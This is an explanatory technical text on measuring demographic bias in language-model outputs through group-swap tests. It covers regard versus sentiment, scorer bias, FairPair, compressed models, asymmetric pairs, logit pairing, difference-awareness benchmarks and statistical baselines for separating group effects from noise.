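Sentiment is the tone of a text, which can differ from the text's attitude towards the person it describes. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of that attitude, called regard. "Hundreds of people wept at the funeral of the nurse who had saved their lives" is sad but shows high regard for the nurse. "He was delighted to be selling stolen phones again" is cheerful but shows low regard for the man.

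This distinction matters when interpreting sentiment gaps between countries. A model might write about Syrians mostly as victims of war and about Danes mostly as tourists. The texts about Syrians would have lower sentiment even if they were respectful. If the model instead described Syrians as criminals, the sentiment gap might be similar, but the regard gap would be much larger.

Regard isn't a complete measure of bias either. In *FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024), two language models continued descriptions of people at work. The texts about John more often mentioned professional skills, money and technology, while those about Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and traits such as "caring" and "friendly". Both kinds of text can be positive in tone and show high regard while still reflecting a stereotype. To find such differences, a tester has to compare the words or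 topics, or have people or another language model compare whole texts.

### When the scorer reacts to the name

A scorer can create a gap between groups where the writing model has none. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues took a sentence from Sheng and colleagues' research, in which a model described a white man as bigoted and homophobic, and changed only "white" to "black". This raised the scores from Detoxify, a widely used set of free toxicity classifiers, by 14% for toxicity, 24% for obscenity and 43% for insults.

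Scoring only the continuation helps, but the continuation often repeats the identifier. In Huang and colleagues' news model, it did so for 10% of occupation prompts, 23% of country prompts and 28% of name prompts.

One remedy is a scorer that can't react to identifiers. Huang and colleagues' word counter divides the number of positive words by the total number of positive and negative words. It has no learned association with any country or name, but it correctly classified only 69.6% of a standard set of film-review sentences, compared with 92.7% for the BERT classifier. A tester can use both to check whether a gap depends on using the BERT classifier, which is more accurate but may be biased.

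Another remedy is to mask the identifier by replacing it with the same neutral placeholder in every text. Bouchard recommends this before counting how many words two responses share, so that "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" count as the same answer. Masking can also be useful before scoring sentiment or toxicity. However, it removes only the words on the tester's list, so mentions of a mosque or a husband, or features of a dialect, may still reveal the group. The placeholder can also make a sentence unlike the ordinary text the scorer was trained on.

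### Comparing texts about the same group

FairPair, the method of Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, keeps the name but makes it the same in both sets of texts. It has four steps:

1. The model continues a prompt such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" many times.
2. The tester changes the prompt to "Jane is a woman, working as a doctor", and the model continues that version many times.
3. Another language model rewrites John's continuations so that they are about Jane.
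4. The tester compares the rewritten texts with those that the model wrote about Jane in the first place.

Every text now mentions Jane, so a scorer biased against the name would lower both sets of scores. Any remaining difference should come from what the model wrote about each person.

FairPair also takes into account that two continuations of the same prompt differ. If $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ are the scores of John's rewritten texts and $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ those of Jane's original texts, the average difference between the sets is

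$$B = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |u_i - v_j|.$$

Let $V_u$ and $V_v$ be the average differences between two texts within the same set. The final measure is

$$F = \frac{B^2}{V_u V_v}.$$

A value of *F* near 1 means that texts from different sets differ about as much as texts from the same set. The scores for the two countries above give *B* = 0.4, with average differences of 0.133 within country A and 0.533 within country B, so *F* = 2.25. FairPair therefore reflects a difference in spread that the average scores do not show.

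Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues applied the method to six older models, using 100 continuations per prompt. For sentiment, *F* was between 1.00 and 1.03 for five of the models and 1.09 for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Values this close to 1 aren't necessarily negligible, because *F* rises slowly. If the scores in both sets follow a bell curve with the same spread, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations raises *F* only to about 1.08. InstructGPT's texts about Jane varied more in sentiment than those about John, so its higher *F* doesn't necessarily mean that one of them got more positive texts.

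The method depends on accurate rewriting. Automatic checks accepted 98% to 99.7% of the rewrites, but at least one rewrite that the researchers counted as correct contains an error. It changed "he" to "she" throughout a passage where some of the pronouns seem to refer to a different man.

Putting the same name in both sets doesn't make the scorer accurate either. If a classifier gives nearly every text about a group a very high toxicity score, a real difference has little room to show. Some details also suit only one name, so a story about John growing a beard may get an odd score when it is about Jane. Running the comparison twice, once with all texts about Jane and once with all texts about John, would help reveal such problems.

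Testers who rely on Perspective API will have to change scorers when it closes at the end of 2026. After that, nobody can use it to repeat an old test or score a new model on the same scale. Researchers can keep running free classifiers on their own computers, such as Toxic-BERT, part of the Detoxify set. But Toxic-BERT's scores are sensitive to disability terms and dialect, so masking or same-group comparisons become more important.

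### Career advice for different users

Scorer bias is less of a concern when the identifier describes the user, because the reply may never mention the identifier. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give different career advice to users who describe themselves differently. They wrote 30 requests and put a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each one. The statements covered all eight combinations of two ages, two genders and two origins (US-born or immigrant). The 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each answered every request once per identity, producing 480 replies in total.

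Neither model refused any request. The researchers measured sentiment with VADER and used word lists to count polite phrases, discouraging words and hedges such as "might" and "perhaps". The table shows the largest differences they reported for sentiment in Llama and for hedging in GPT-4.

| Model and measure | Lower average | Higher average | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
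| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born woman, 0.40 | Younger US-born man, 0.73 | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.58) | 0.012 |
| GPT-4, hedging | Older US-born woman, 0.40 | Younger immigrant man, 0.77 | 0.37 (0.03 to 0.70) | 0.033 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant woman, 0.55 | Younger immigrant man, 0.75 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.047 |
| Llama, sentiment | Older immigrant woman, 0.55 | Younger US-born man, 0.79 | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) | 0.070 |

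The difference in hedging is small in practice. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but all the published averages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they are counts per reply. Either way, younger men got at most about half an extra hedging word in a reply of around 150 words. A few hedges can also make advice more accurate.

The statistical evidence is weak too. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight identities on four measures for two models, a total of 224 tests. About 11 of these would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if identity had no effect. They did not correct for this, and they describe the results as a source of hypotheses for further research. A Bonferroni correction for only the 28 comparisons of GPT-4's hedging would have required a p-value below about 0.002.

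The audit collected only one reply per prompt and identity, so it also can't show how much the replies vary when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers used a setting that makes the models' word choices less random, but it doesn't remove the variation. Collecting several replies to each prompt would be an easy way to measure it.

### Compressed models

A model that passes a swap test may behave differently after quantization, which compresses the model by storing its numbers with fewer bits and therefore less precision. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights takes up about 5 gigabytes instead of 15. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) applied three compression methods in seven settings to four models and measured the sentiment and toxicity of the models' texts by gender, race and religion.

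Most of the prompts for this part came from BOLD, a 2021 dataset of sentence openings taken from Wikipedia articles about different groups, and from a set of toxic prompts. With the toxic prompts, the researchers told the models to write as a member of a given group. Toxic-BERT scored toxicity, and VADER classified the texts as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

The table shows BOLD results for one compression method, AWQ, and two ordinary chat models. Toxicity is the percentage of texts that the scorer classified as toxic. Sentiment is the average label multiplied by 100.

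| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: toxicity | Llama 3.1 8B: sentiment | Qwen2.5 14B: toxicity | Qwen2.5 14B: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 74.3 | 56.5 | 88.4 |
| 8-bit | 88.2 | 73.7 | 55.7 | 88.7 |
| 4-bit | 76.6 | 68.8 | 50.4 | 88.6 |
| 3-bit | 52.4 | 66.0 | 19.4 | 87.9 |

The toxicity figures are so high because Marcuzzi and colleagues told the models to write toxic text. The figures don't show how often the models would do so in normal use. A compressed model may also score lower because it is worse at following instructions. The researchers tried to limit this problem by having a larger model remove replies that didn't carry out the task. They also showed that shorter replies didn't explain the drop.

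Compression changed the gaps between groups much less than it changed the overall level. Differences in toxicity between groups rarely changed by more than five percentage points. Compression affected sentiment similarly across genders and races, but it raised scores for some religions and lowered them for others. Average sentiment remained positive for every group.

BOLD takes each group's openings from different Wikipedia passages rather than swapping groups within the same text, so a sentiment gap between two religions may come from the articles. Comparing the original and compressed versions of a model is more reliable because both received the same openings. Even in this comparison, group names may affect Toxic-BERT's scores, so a change in how often a model repeats those names could look like a change in toxicity.

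Each model also wrote only one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely next word. This makes the results easy to repeat but leaves out the less likely texts that users would see under the more random settings common in chatbots. The reasoning models in the study produced too few usable toxic texts to compare groups.

Compression can change other biases even when sentiment stays stable. Marcuzzi and colleagues also asked models questions without enough information to answer them, and measured how much more often the models chose the stereotype than its opposite. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference rose from 3.8 percentage points in the original to 13.0 in the 3-bit version.

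## When the answer should stay the same

A gap between two scores is a fault in the model only if the two texts should get the same score. In an asymmetric pair, swapping the group changes the correct score, so a model that gives both texts the same score has scored at least one of them wrongly.

### Four hard cases

"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ in meaning. Garg and colleagues point out that people online often use "gay" as an insult, while "straight" has no such use. The swap turns an insult into an odd remark, so a toxicity model should score the original higher. A sentiment model should usually rate the original as more negative too, because the speaker is disparaging something. In "Some people are gay", the word refers to sexual orientation, so the "straight" version should get the same score.

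The colour words keep their meaning in "black power" and "white power", but the first phrase was a slogan of the American movement for Black political and economic independence in the 1960s, and the second is a slogan of white supremacists. Changing the colour can make a harmless comment toxic if the comment uses the phrase as a rallying cry. But "She wrote a history of the black power movement" is harmless with either colour, and a toxicity model should treat both versions alike. A list of forbidden swaps can't separate these cases, because whether the model's answer should change depends on the rest of the sentence.

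Prabhakaran and colleagues give the examples "He is like Hitler" and "He is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores because the meaning of the comparison depends entirely on what readers already know about the person named. In "He wrote a book about ...", readers can infer little about the writer's feelings from the name, so the scores should be close whichever name is used.

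Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that their name-swapping test is wrong about some sentences, but they argue that trends across many varied texts still reveal bias. This holds if the exceptions are rare or cancel out, but not if a name's reputation pushes most sentences in the same direction. In their test, "I agree with him" could become "I agree with Hitler", and a model that gave such sentences higher toxicity scores on average would be right. Because the names belonged to controversial people, some of the measured effects may reflect reputation rather than bias.

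The hardest case is a stereotype about only one group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the remark "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women," which implies that women are less qualified. Replacing "women" with "men" removes most of that implication, because few people believe the same of men. A toxicity model should therefore not have to score the two versions equally.

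Wang and colleagues add the moral claim that an offensive statement does more harm when it reinforces an existing stereotype about a marginalised group. The harm can therefore differ even when two sentences make the same claim about different groups, such as "Women are stupid" and "Men are stupid". These should get the same score on a website that protects everyone equally from insults based on sex, but different scores on one that gives weight to existing disadvantage. The sentences themselves don't show which rule is better, so the tester has to choose one before calling a gap in scores an error.

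### Testing only harmless comments

As a shortcut around asymmetric pairs, Garg and colleagues relied mainly on their results for harmless comments.

Suppose a list has 50 identity terms, and a sentence is toxic only when it names one particular group, because it then expresses a stereotype about that group. If the original comment names that group, it is toxic, and all 49 swaps make it harmless. If the original names any other group, it is harmless, and only one of its 49 swaps makes it toxic. Harmless originals therefore produce far fewer asymmetric pairs, in which the swap changes the correct label.

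The shortcut still misses some swaps that should change the answer. Garg and colleagues mention harmless comments about "black power", which are more likely to become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power".

Using only harmless comments also excludes many good tests. "I hate women" and "I hate immigrants" are both hateful, and a moderation model should catch both. A test limited to harmless comments would have missed the largest gaps Wang and Song found, which were in hateful sentences about women.

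Labels are little help in finding asymmetric pairs, where the swap changes the correct answer, in sentiment tasks. In toxicity tasks, these pairs usually involve an attack on one group, so the text is labeled toxic. In sentiment tasks, they can occur under either label. Swapping the names turns the positive "He is like Gandhi" into the negative "He is like Hitler", and the reverse swap turns negative into positive. Garg and colleagues also expect no clean split by label in sentiment tasks. Testers therefore have to choose the sentences with care, or read the pairs and remove the bad ones.

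### What equal scores cost

Garg and colleagues also tried to train toxicity models that give equal scores. They used about 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and small neural networks, and they averaged the results of ten training runs for each method. They used 35 identity terms in training and held back another 12 to see whether any improvement would carry over to new terms. They compared three methods with ordinary training:

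- Blindness gives the model the same placeholder for every identity term on the list, so it can't distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight".
- Augmentation adds swapped copies of comments to the training data, each with the label of the original. If raters marked "That's so gay" as toxic, the model also learns from a copy that marks "That's so straight" as toxic.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently.

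With logit pairing, the model learns by minimising

$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|,$$

where *J* is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label *y*, and *x′* is a randomly chosen swapped version of *x*. The logit *g* is the model's raw score before it becomes a number *f* between 0 and 1. The constant *λ* sets how much equality matters compared with accuracy.

The table shows the average score gap on comments from another forum. The last column covers the 12 terms that were not in the training list.

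| Training method | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Harmless comments, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, *λ* = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, *λ* = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, *λ* = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Logit pairing on harmless comments only, *λ* = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

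Logit pairing with *λ* = 1 cut the gap on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.007. It also cut the gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.010, even though many of those comments are toxic only because of the group they attack.

Garg and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. The gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, probably because the model learned to represent all identity terms in almost the same way, which made them hard to distinguish in toxic comments too. The average similarity between identity terms (where 1 means their representations point in the same direction) was 0.25 after ordinary training, 0.87 with logit pairing at *λ* = 5, and 0.81 when the penalty covered only harmless comments.

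Among comments that mention a group, the models with small gaps recognised more of the harmless comments but missed more of the toxic ones. This tradeoff was not visible in the overall accuracy figures. With every method, the chance that the model ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one stayed at about 96%.

To find out why, Garg and colleagues compared a model trained with the strongest logit pairing (*λ* = 5) to one trained normally. The paired model missed 83 toxic comments that the normal model had caught, and caught 20 that the normal model had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric pair, compared with none of the 20. By that count, about a third of the newly missed comments should not have received the same score as their pair.

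The other 56 errors probably occurred because logit pairing weakened the association between words such as "gay" and toxicity in abusive text as well as harmless text. That association caused false alarms in the ordinary model, but it also helped the model catch real abuse.

The new errors were also unevenly spread across groups. The share of toxic comments that the model caught differed between two groups by an average of 11.2 percentage points, up from 8.2. But a mild penalty, with *λ* = 0.05, halved the score gap on harmless comments and slightly reduced the difference in toxic comments caught, to 7.8 points.

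The improvement hardly carried over to the 12 new terms. Their gap started at 0.091 and fell to 0.076 at best, and the version trained only on harmless comments widened it slightly. A developer who trains and tests with the same list of groups could therefore conclude that a model is fair when it still treats unlisted groups differently.

### Choosing which pairs should match

A more precise approach is to decide for each pair whether the scores should match. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) does this automatically. One of its examples is a sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The sentence is still hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but it no longer makes sense as the same attack if "women" does.

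One filter uses GPT-2 to estimate how likely each version of a sentence is, and keeps a swap only if the new version is at least as likely as the original. GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes, so a sentence about terrorism should become less likely when "Muslim" is changed to another group, and the filter would then drop the swap.

The researchers tested the filter on posts from Gab, a social network. They took 500 posts in which GPT-2 rated the original group most likely, hid the group and tried to guess it themselves from four options. They were right 75% of the time, which suggests that these posts contained language specific to one group. The filter was less reliable at choosing between two swaps, where the researchers agreed with its choice in 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

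GPT-2 gives any sentence a lower probability if it contains an uncommon term, so the filter may also drop a valid swap from "gay" to "pansexual" just because "pansexual" is rare.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then used the filtered pairs for logit pairing in a BERT classifier. On a set of Gab posts, this classifier scored 73.3 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, the same as the ordinary classifier, while pairing only harmless comments, as Garg and colleagues had done, lowered the score to 70.0. On simple template sentences, the average gap in raw scores fell from 1.99 to 0.87.

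But the gap on sentences containing stereotypes also fell, from 2.22 to 0.75, almost exactly as much as with Garg and colleagues' version. The researchers count this as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with their own argument that a model should take account of stereotypes aimed at particular groups. Filtering the training pairs seems to have protected accuracy but not to have stopped the model from scoring the two sentences in each removed pair similarly.

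### The case for difference awareness

Wang and colleagues argue that fairness research in general has come to treat any difference between groups as bias, even though some differences are correct or desirable. For example, American law has imposed compulsory military service on men but not on women, and a model whose output contradicts this is wrong.

A review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. Those 32 include the Equity Evaluation Corpus and the disability test by Venkit and colleagues. One reason the review gives for the popularity of this approach is that changing the group and checking whether the output changes is easy to automate.

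Wang and colleagues' remedy starts with stating whether a test is descriptive or normative. Descriptive questions concern facts, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative questions concern values, such as which of two insults is more harmful, and the tester should state which values the correct answer assumes. Many writing tests fit neither category. If a model continues "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" differently, it's unclear from the prompt whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. They consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a difference is wrong.

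One benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four descriptive and four normative. In half of the questions in each set, the correct answer picks one group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. In the set closest to toxicity detection, the model must choose the more harmful of two phrases, such as "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans" and the same joke about Europeans. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to swap the groups and removed phrases containing words with no fair counterpart, such as "Hitler" or the worst racial slur.

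They report two scores. If *A* is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks a group, and *W* is the number on which it picks a group when it should treat both the same, then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

A model that treats the groups equally in every answer scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores one third on both.

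Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that they were not. Encouraging models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the value questions, but the models then also picked a group when they should have treated both equally.

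### Newer models and the limits of the benchmark

Newer models still tend to treat groups equally. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the four normative sets. When asked which phrase is more harmful, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the expected group 27% of the time, Kimi K2.6 50% and GLM-5.1 13%.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as an easy rule. They therefore had the model first decide whether group membership mattered and then answer the question. This raised the three scores to 44%, 79% and 65%.

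It is unclear why the extra step helped. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 43.9% on these questions when the researchers replaced its first decision with the correct one and 42.7% when they replaced it with the wrong one, so the gain apparently did not depend on the model making the right distinction.

It also led to overcorrection elsewhere, including on questions about whether there should be extra efforts to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 77% to 90% on questions where the benchmark's correct answer is to support such efforts. On questions where the correct answer is equal treatment, its score fell from about 44% to 14%, as inferred from the published figures.

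These scores may understate what current models can do, because Zhang and colleagues limited answers to a single token (roughly one word), which left no room for written reasoning. Scores also depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the recruitment questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A single score is therefore weak evidence of this model's views.

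A model can also score low on a normative set because its answers reflect different values from the benchmark's, even if it detects the relevant difference. For example, many people oppose recruitment efforts aimed at one race. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values suit their purpose rather than average them all.

The phrase questions have a weakness as a toxicity test. The half where both phrases should be judged equal contains only harmless sentences about different people, such as short descriptions of an actress and a singer, and no insults that are equally bad whichever group they name. A model could therefore do well by always choosing the marginalised group when a phrase is offensive, even if it ignored serious abuse of everyone else.

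### Invariant, dependent or agnostic

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,582 pairs of chatbot requests that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They gave each pair one of three labels, adding a third option for pairs on which reasonable people could disagree.

| Label | What the answers should do | Example | Pairs |
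|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Use the information about the group | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if the group changes what a correct answer contains. This can happen when one version is factually impossible, the answer has to list different people, health risks differ, or the user asks about a resource that isn't the same for both groups. Names and pronouns may differ even in an invariant pair. Demir and colleagues developed the rules with domain experts, had GPT-5.6 Sol label the pairs, and used the labels to train a model to respond consistently to the invariant pairs only.

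The scheme also suits toxicity tests. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" would be an invariant pair, while "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" would be a dependent one. "Women are stupid" and "Men are stupid" could be agnostic until a website sets its rule. A tester could then count different scores as an error only for invariant pairs, and equal scores as an error for dependent ones.

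Demir and colleagues themselves raise the objection that such labels present disputed moral judgements as facts, and they call the labels "contestable normative claims". They reply that their rules limit the labeller's freedom: positively framed requests are invariant by default, a dependent label must name the specific content that should differ, and unclear cases are labelled agnostic. They also plan to release the pairs without their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their judgements as the truth. As further support, they scored answers to the agnostic pairs under both the invariant and the dependent rubric, and their training methods beat ordinary training under both.

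This reply works well for cases everyone recognises as borderline. It works less well for the pairs labelled invariant, which make up two thirds of the data, because making equal treatment the default is one of the choices in dispute. One of their invariant pairs is the question of how "a white person" or "a black person" can reach a long-term savings goal. A model they trained gave both users similar basic advice, but it also told the Black user about free budgeting tools from Black-led organisations and added dubious statistics about Black savers. The statistics are a fault whichever label the pair has. Suggesting the budgeting tools is a fault if the pair is invariant, but someone who thinks community resources are relevant to the question could label the pair dependent and count the suggestion as good advice.

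## Telling a group effect from noise

Even when both texts deserve the same score, a difference between their scores may have nothing to do with the group. A model that generates its answers partly at random can score the same text differently on different runs. Models can also react to small wording changes that are irrelevant to the task. Some identifiers make a sentence unusual, so the model may be reacting to the odd phrasing rather than to the group.

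### The same flip rate, two different results

A flip rate can leave out a lot of information. Suppose a tester runs two toxicity models on 1,000 pairs of harmless comments, and the comments in each pair are identical except that one is about a woman and the other is about a man. For both models, the label flips in 149 pairs.

| | Flags only the comment about a woman | Flags only the comment about a man | Flip rate | Difference in share flagged |
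|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 74 | 14.9% | 0.1 points |
| Model B | 140 | 9 | 14.9% | 13.1 points |

If the flips had no overall direction, each would be like a coin toss, and 149 tosses usually give between 63 and 86 heads. A standard test for this, McNemar's test, divides the difference between the two counts, *b* and *c*, by the square root of their sum:

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

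Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2. The value is 0.08 for model A and 10.7 for model B, so only model B clearly flags comments about women more often.

Model A's flips could be random, or they could be real reactions to gender that cancel out, for example if the model is harsher on women in comments about driving and on men in comments about childcare. To find out, the tester needs a baseline for how often harmless rewording changes the label when the gender stays the same. The tester also needs to measure the direction of the flips, because a comparison with the baseline can miss a bias. If rewording flips 141 labels in 1,000, both models seem hardly more sensitive to gender than to wording, although model B's bias is obvious.

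### Randomness in the output

The simplest baseline is to run the same text several times and compare the outputs. FairPair includes this comparison in its score, but the career-advice audit could not make it because it collected only one reply per prompt. Setting a model to always choose the most likely next word reduces the variation but may not remove it, because the software that runs large models can introduce small differences. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran every prompt twice for this reason in *Bias in the Tails*.

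Without a check for noise, some measures show a gap between groups where none exists. In *GPF-LiveNews*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models what current news stories meant for each of 42 identity groups, and recorded the range of sentiment scores within each category. The religion category has seven groups. If a model's scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest and lowest of seven scores would differ by about 0.27 on average, even if the model ignored religion.

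For differences in meaning, Haque and colleagues define a correction that removes this effect:

$$\text{corrected difference} = \max(0,\; D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}).$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average distance between replies to different identities, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between repeated replies to the same identity. Their sentiment measures lack this correction, so the published ranges mix group effects with random variation.

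Yang and colleagues tested whether ruling out random variation is enough, using 100 patient descriptions from MedPerturb, a dataset for testing medical language models. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as laboratory tests. The researchers then edited each description in four separate ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", or adding expressive language such as exclamations.

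Each model answered every version ten times. For each edit, the researchers pooled the ten answers to the original with the ten answers to the edited version, shuffled them 10,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled sets differed as much as the real ones. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random variation could explain, including two gender swaps. Only two of the 14 also showed more change than rewording the text did, and both involved expressive language. Most of the 14 combinations showed a real effect, but it may have come only from the change in wording.

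### A baseline edit of the same size

Yang and colleagues' method centers on comparing the effect of a group swap with the effect of rewording. They introduce it with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the gender and in 14.1% when they reworded one sentence instead. The difference, about seven questions, could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038) but small.

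The baseline edit should be about as large as the swap, because models' answers change more often when more of the text changes. On the question about managing at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when the rewording altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy rewrite could therefore hide a group effect, while comparing a swap that alters much of the text with a one-word edit could make noise look like a group effect.

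Applied to a toxicity or sentiment classifier, the method has five steps:

1. Measure the share of tokens that the swap changes.
2. Have a language model reword the original text, keeping its meaning and the group, until it has changed about the same share of tokens. Yang and colleagues allowed a difference of half a percentage point and up to 50 attempts. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one that changed fewer tokens than the target.
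3. Run the classifier on the original, the swapped and the reworded text, and record the probability it gives each label.
4. For each text, calculate how far the swap moved these probabilities and how far the rewording moved them.
5. Test whether the swap moved them further on average.

For step 4, Yang and colleagues recommend a measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after an edit, and *M* is their average, it is

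$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)},$$

where *k* runs over the labels. The result is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they have no overlap.

This measure detects changes that don't affect the flip rate. If an edit lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.95 to 0.85, the label stays the same, but the divergence is 0.021. A drop from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the label at a threshold of 0.5, but the divergence is only 0.007.

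Step 5 is a paired test. For each text *i*, the tester subtracts one divergence from the other,

$$\Delta_i = \text{JSD}(P_i, P_i^{\text{swap}}) - \text{JSD}(P_i, P_i^{\text{reworded}}),$$

and checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. Pairing helps because some texts are easy to push in either direction and others are not, so each text serves as its own control.

The divergence has no sign, so it can't separate model A from model B in the invented example. For direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression. If *y* is the model's score, then

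$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{reworded}} = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap changes a man to a woman and −1 if it changes a woman to a man. The coefficient *β* estimates how much a change to "woman" raises or lowers the score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the swap's direction does not explain. Using swaps in both directions is important. If rewording makes every text sound milder, this affects both kinds of swap equally and cancels out, provided the set has as many of one as of the other.

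### Which effects exceeded the baseline

Yang and colleagues applied these tests to several datasets, including some in which earlier researchers had found bias.

| Data | Edit | Result compared with rewording |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb: 100 patient descriptions | Gender and style | 5 of 120 tests significant, all for expressive language on Llama 3.1 8B |
| DiscrimEval: 70 decisions about people | Gender, race and age | None of 14 comparisons significant on either Llama model |
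| Bias in Bios: 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses | Gender | Significant on every measure for both Qwen3 models |

The 120 MedPerturb tests combine four edits, three questions, two models and five measures. Swapping or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect in any of them. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." The style changes looked far more important against this small edit, which again shows that the size of the baseline edit matters. The gender edits still had no significant effect.

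The biographies show that the method can find a bias. The models classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from a man's to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. If the two answers were equally likely, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models usually gave one answer such a high probability that the shift didn't change it. For Qwen3 32B, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

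The result for DiscrimEval is harder to interpret. The dataset asks for a yes-or-no decision about a person, and the comparisons measure each group against a 60-year-old white man. Changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average for Llama 3.1 70B, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yang and colleagues found that the models weren't unusually sensitive to race compared with rewording, but they didn't use the regression to test the direction of the changes, because the comparisons don't fit its two-way coding. The models could therefore still have a systematic preference, with race shifting answers consistently towards "yes" while rewording causes changes of similar size in both directions, as with model B.

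They also used GPT-2 Large to repeat an older study of pain treatment. Five of 28 comparisons between race and gender groups were significant, but in four of them, rewording the patient's description also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on the original finding of racial bias, although it doesn't show directly that the group effect was no larger than the rewording effect.

### Baselines in sentiment and toxicity tests

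None of these datasets involves sentiment or toxicity, so the results are weak evidence of how often noise looks like bias in swap tests for those tasks. The closest sentiment and toxicity tests use other baselines.

Nghiem and colleagues used VADER to score the sentiment of nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models from 2024. They changed only the applicant's name, using names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. To estimate how large a gap could arise by chance, they shuffled the group labels 1,000 times within each set of eight matching summaries. The largest gap in average sentiment between two groups was below 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

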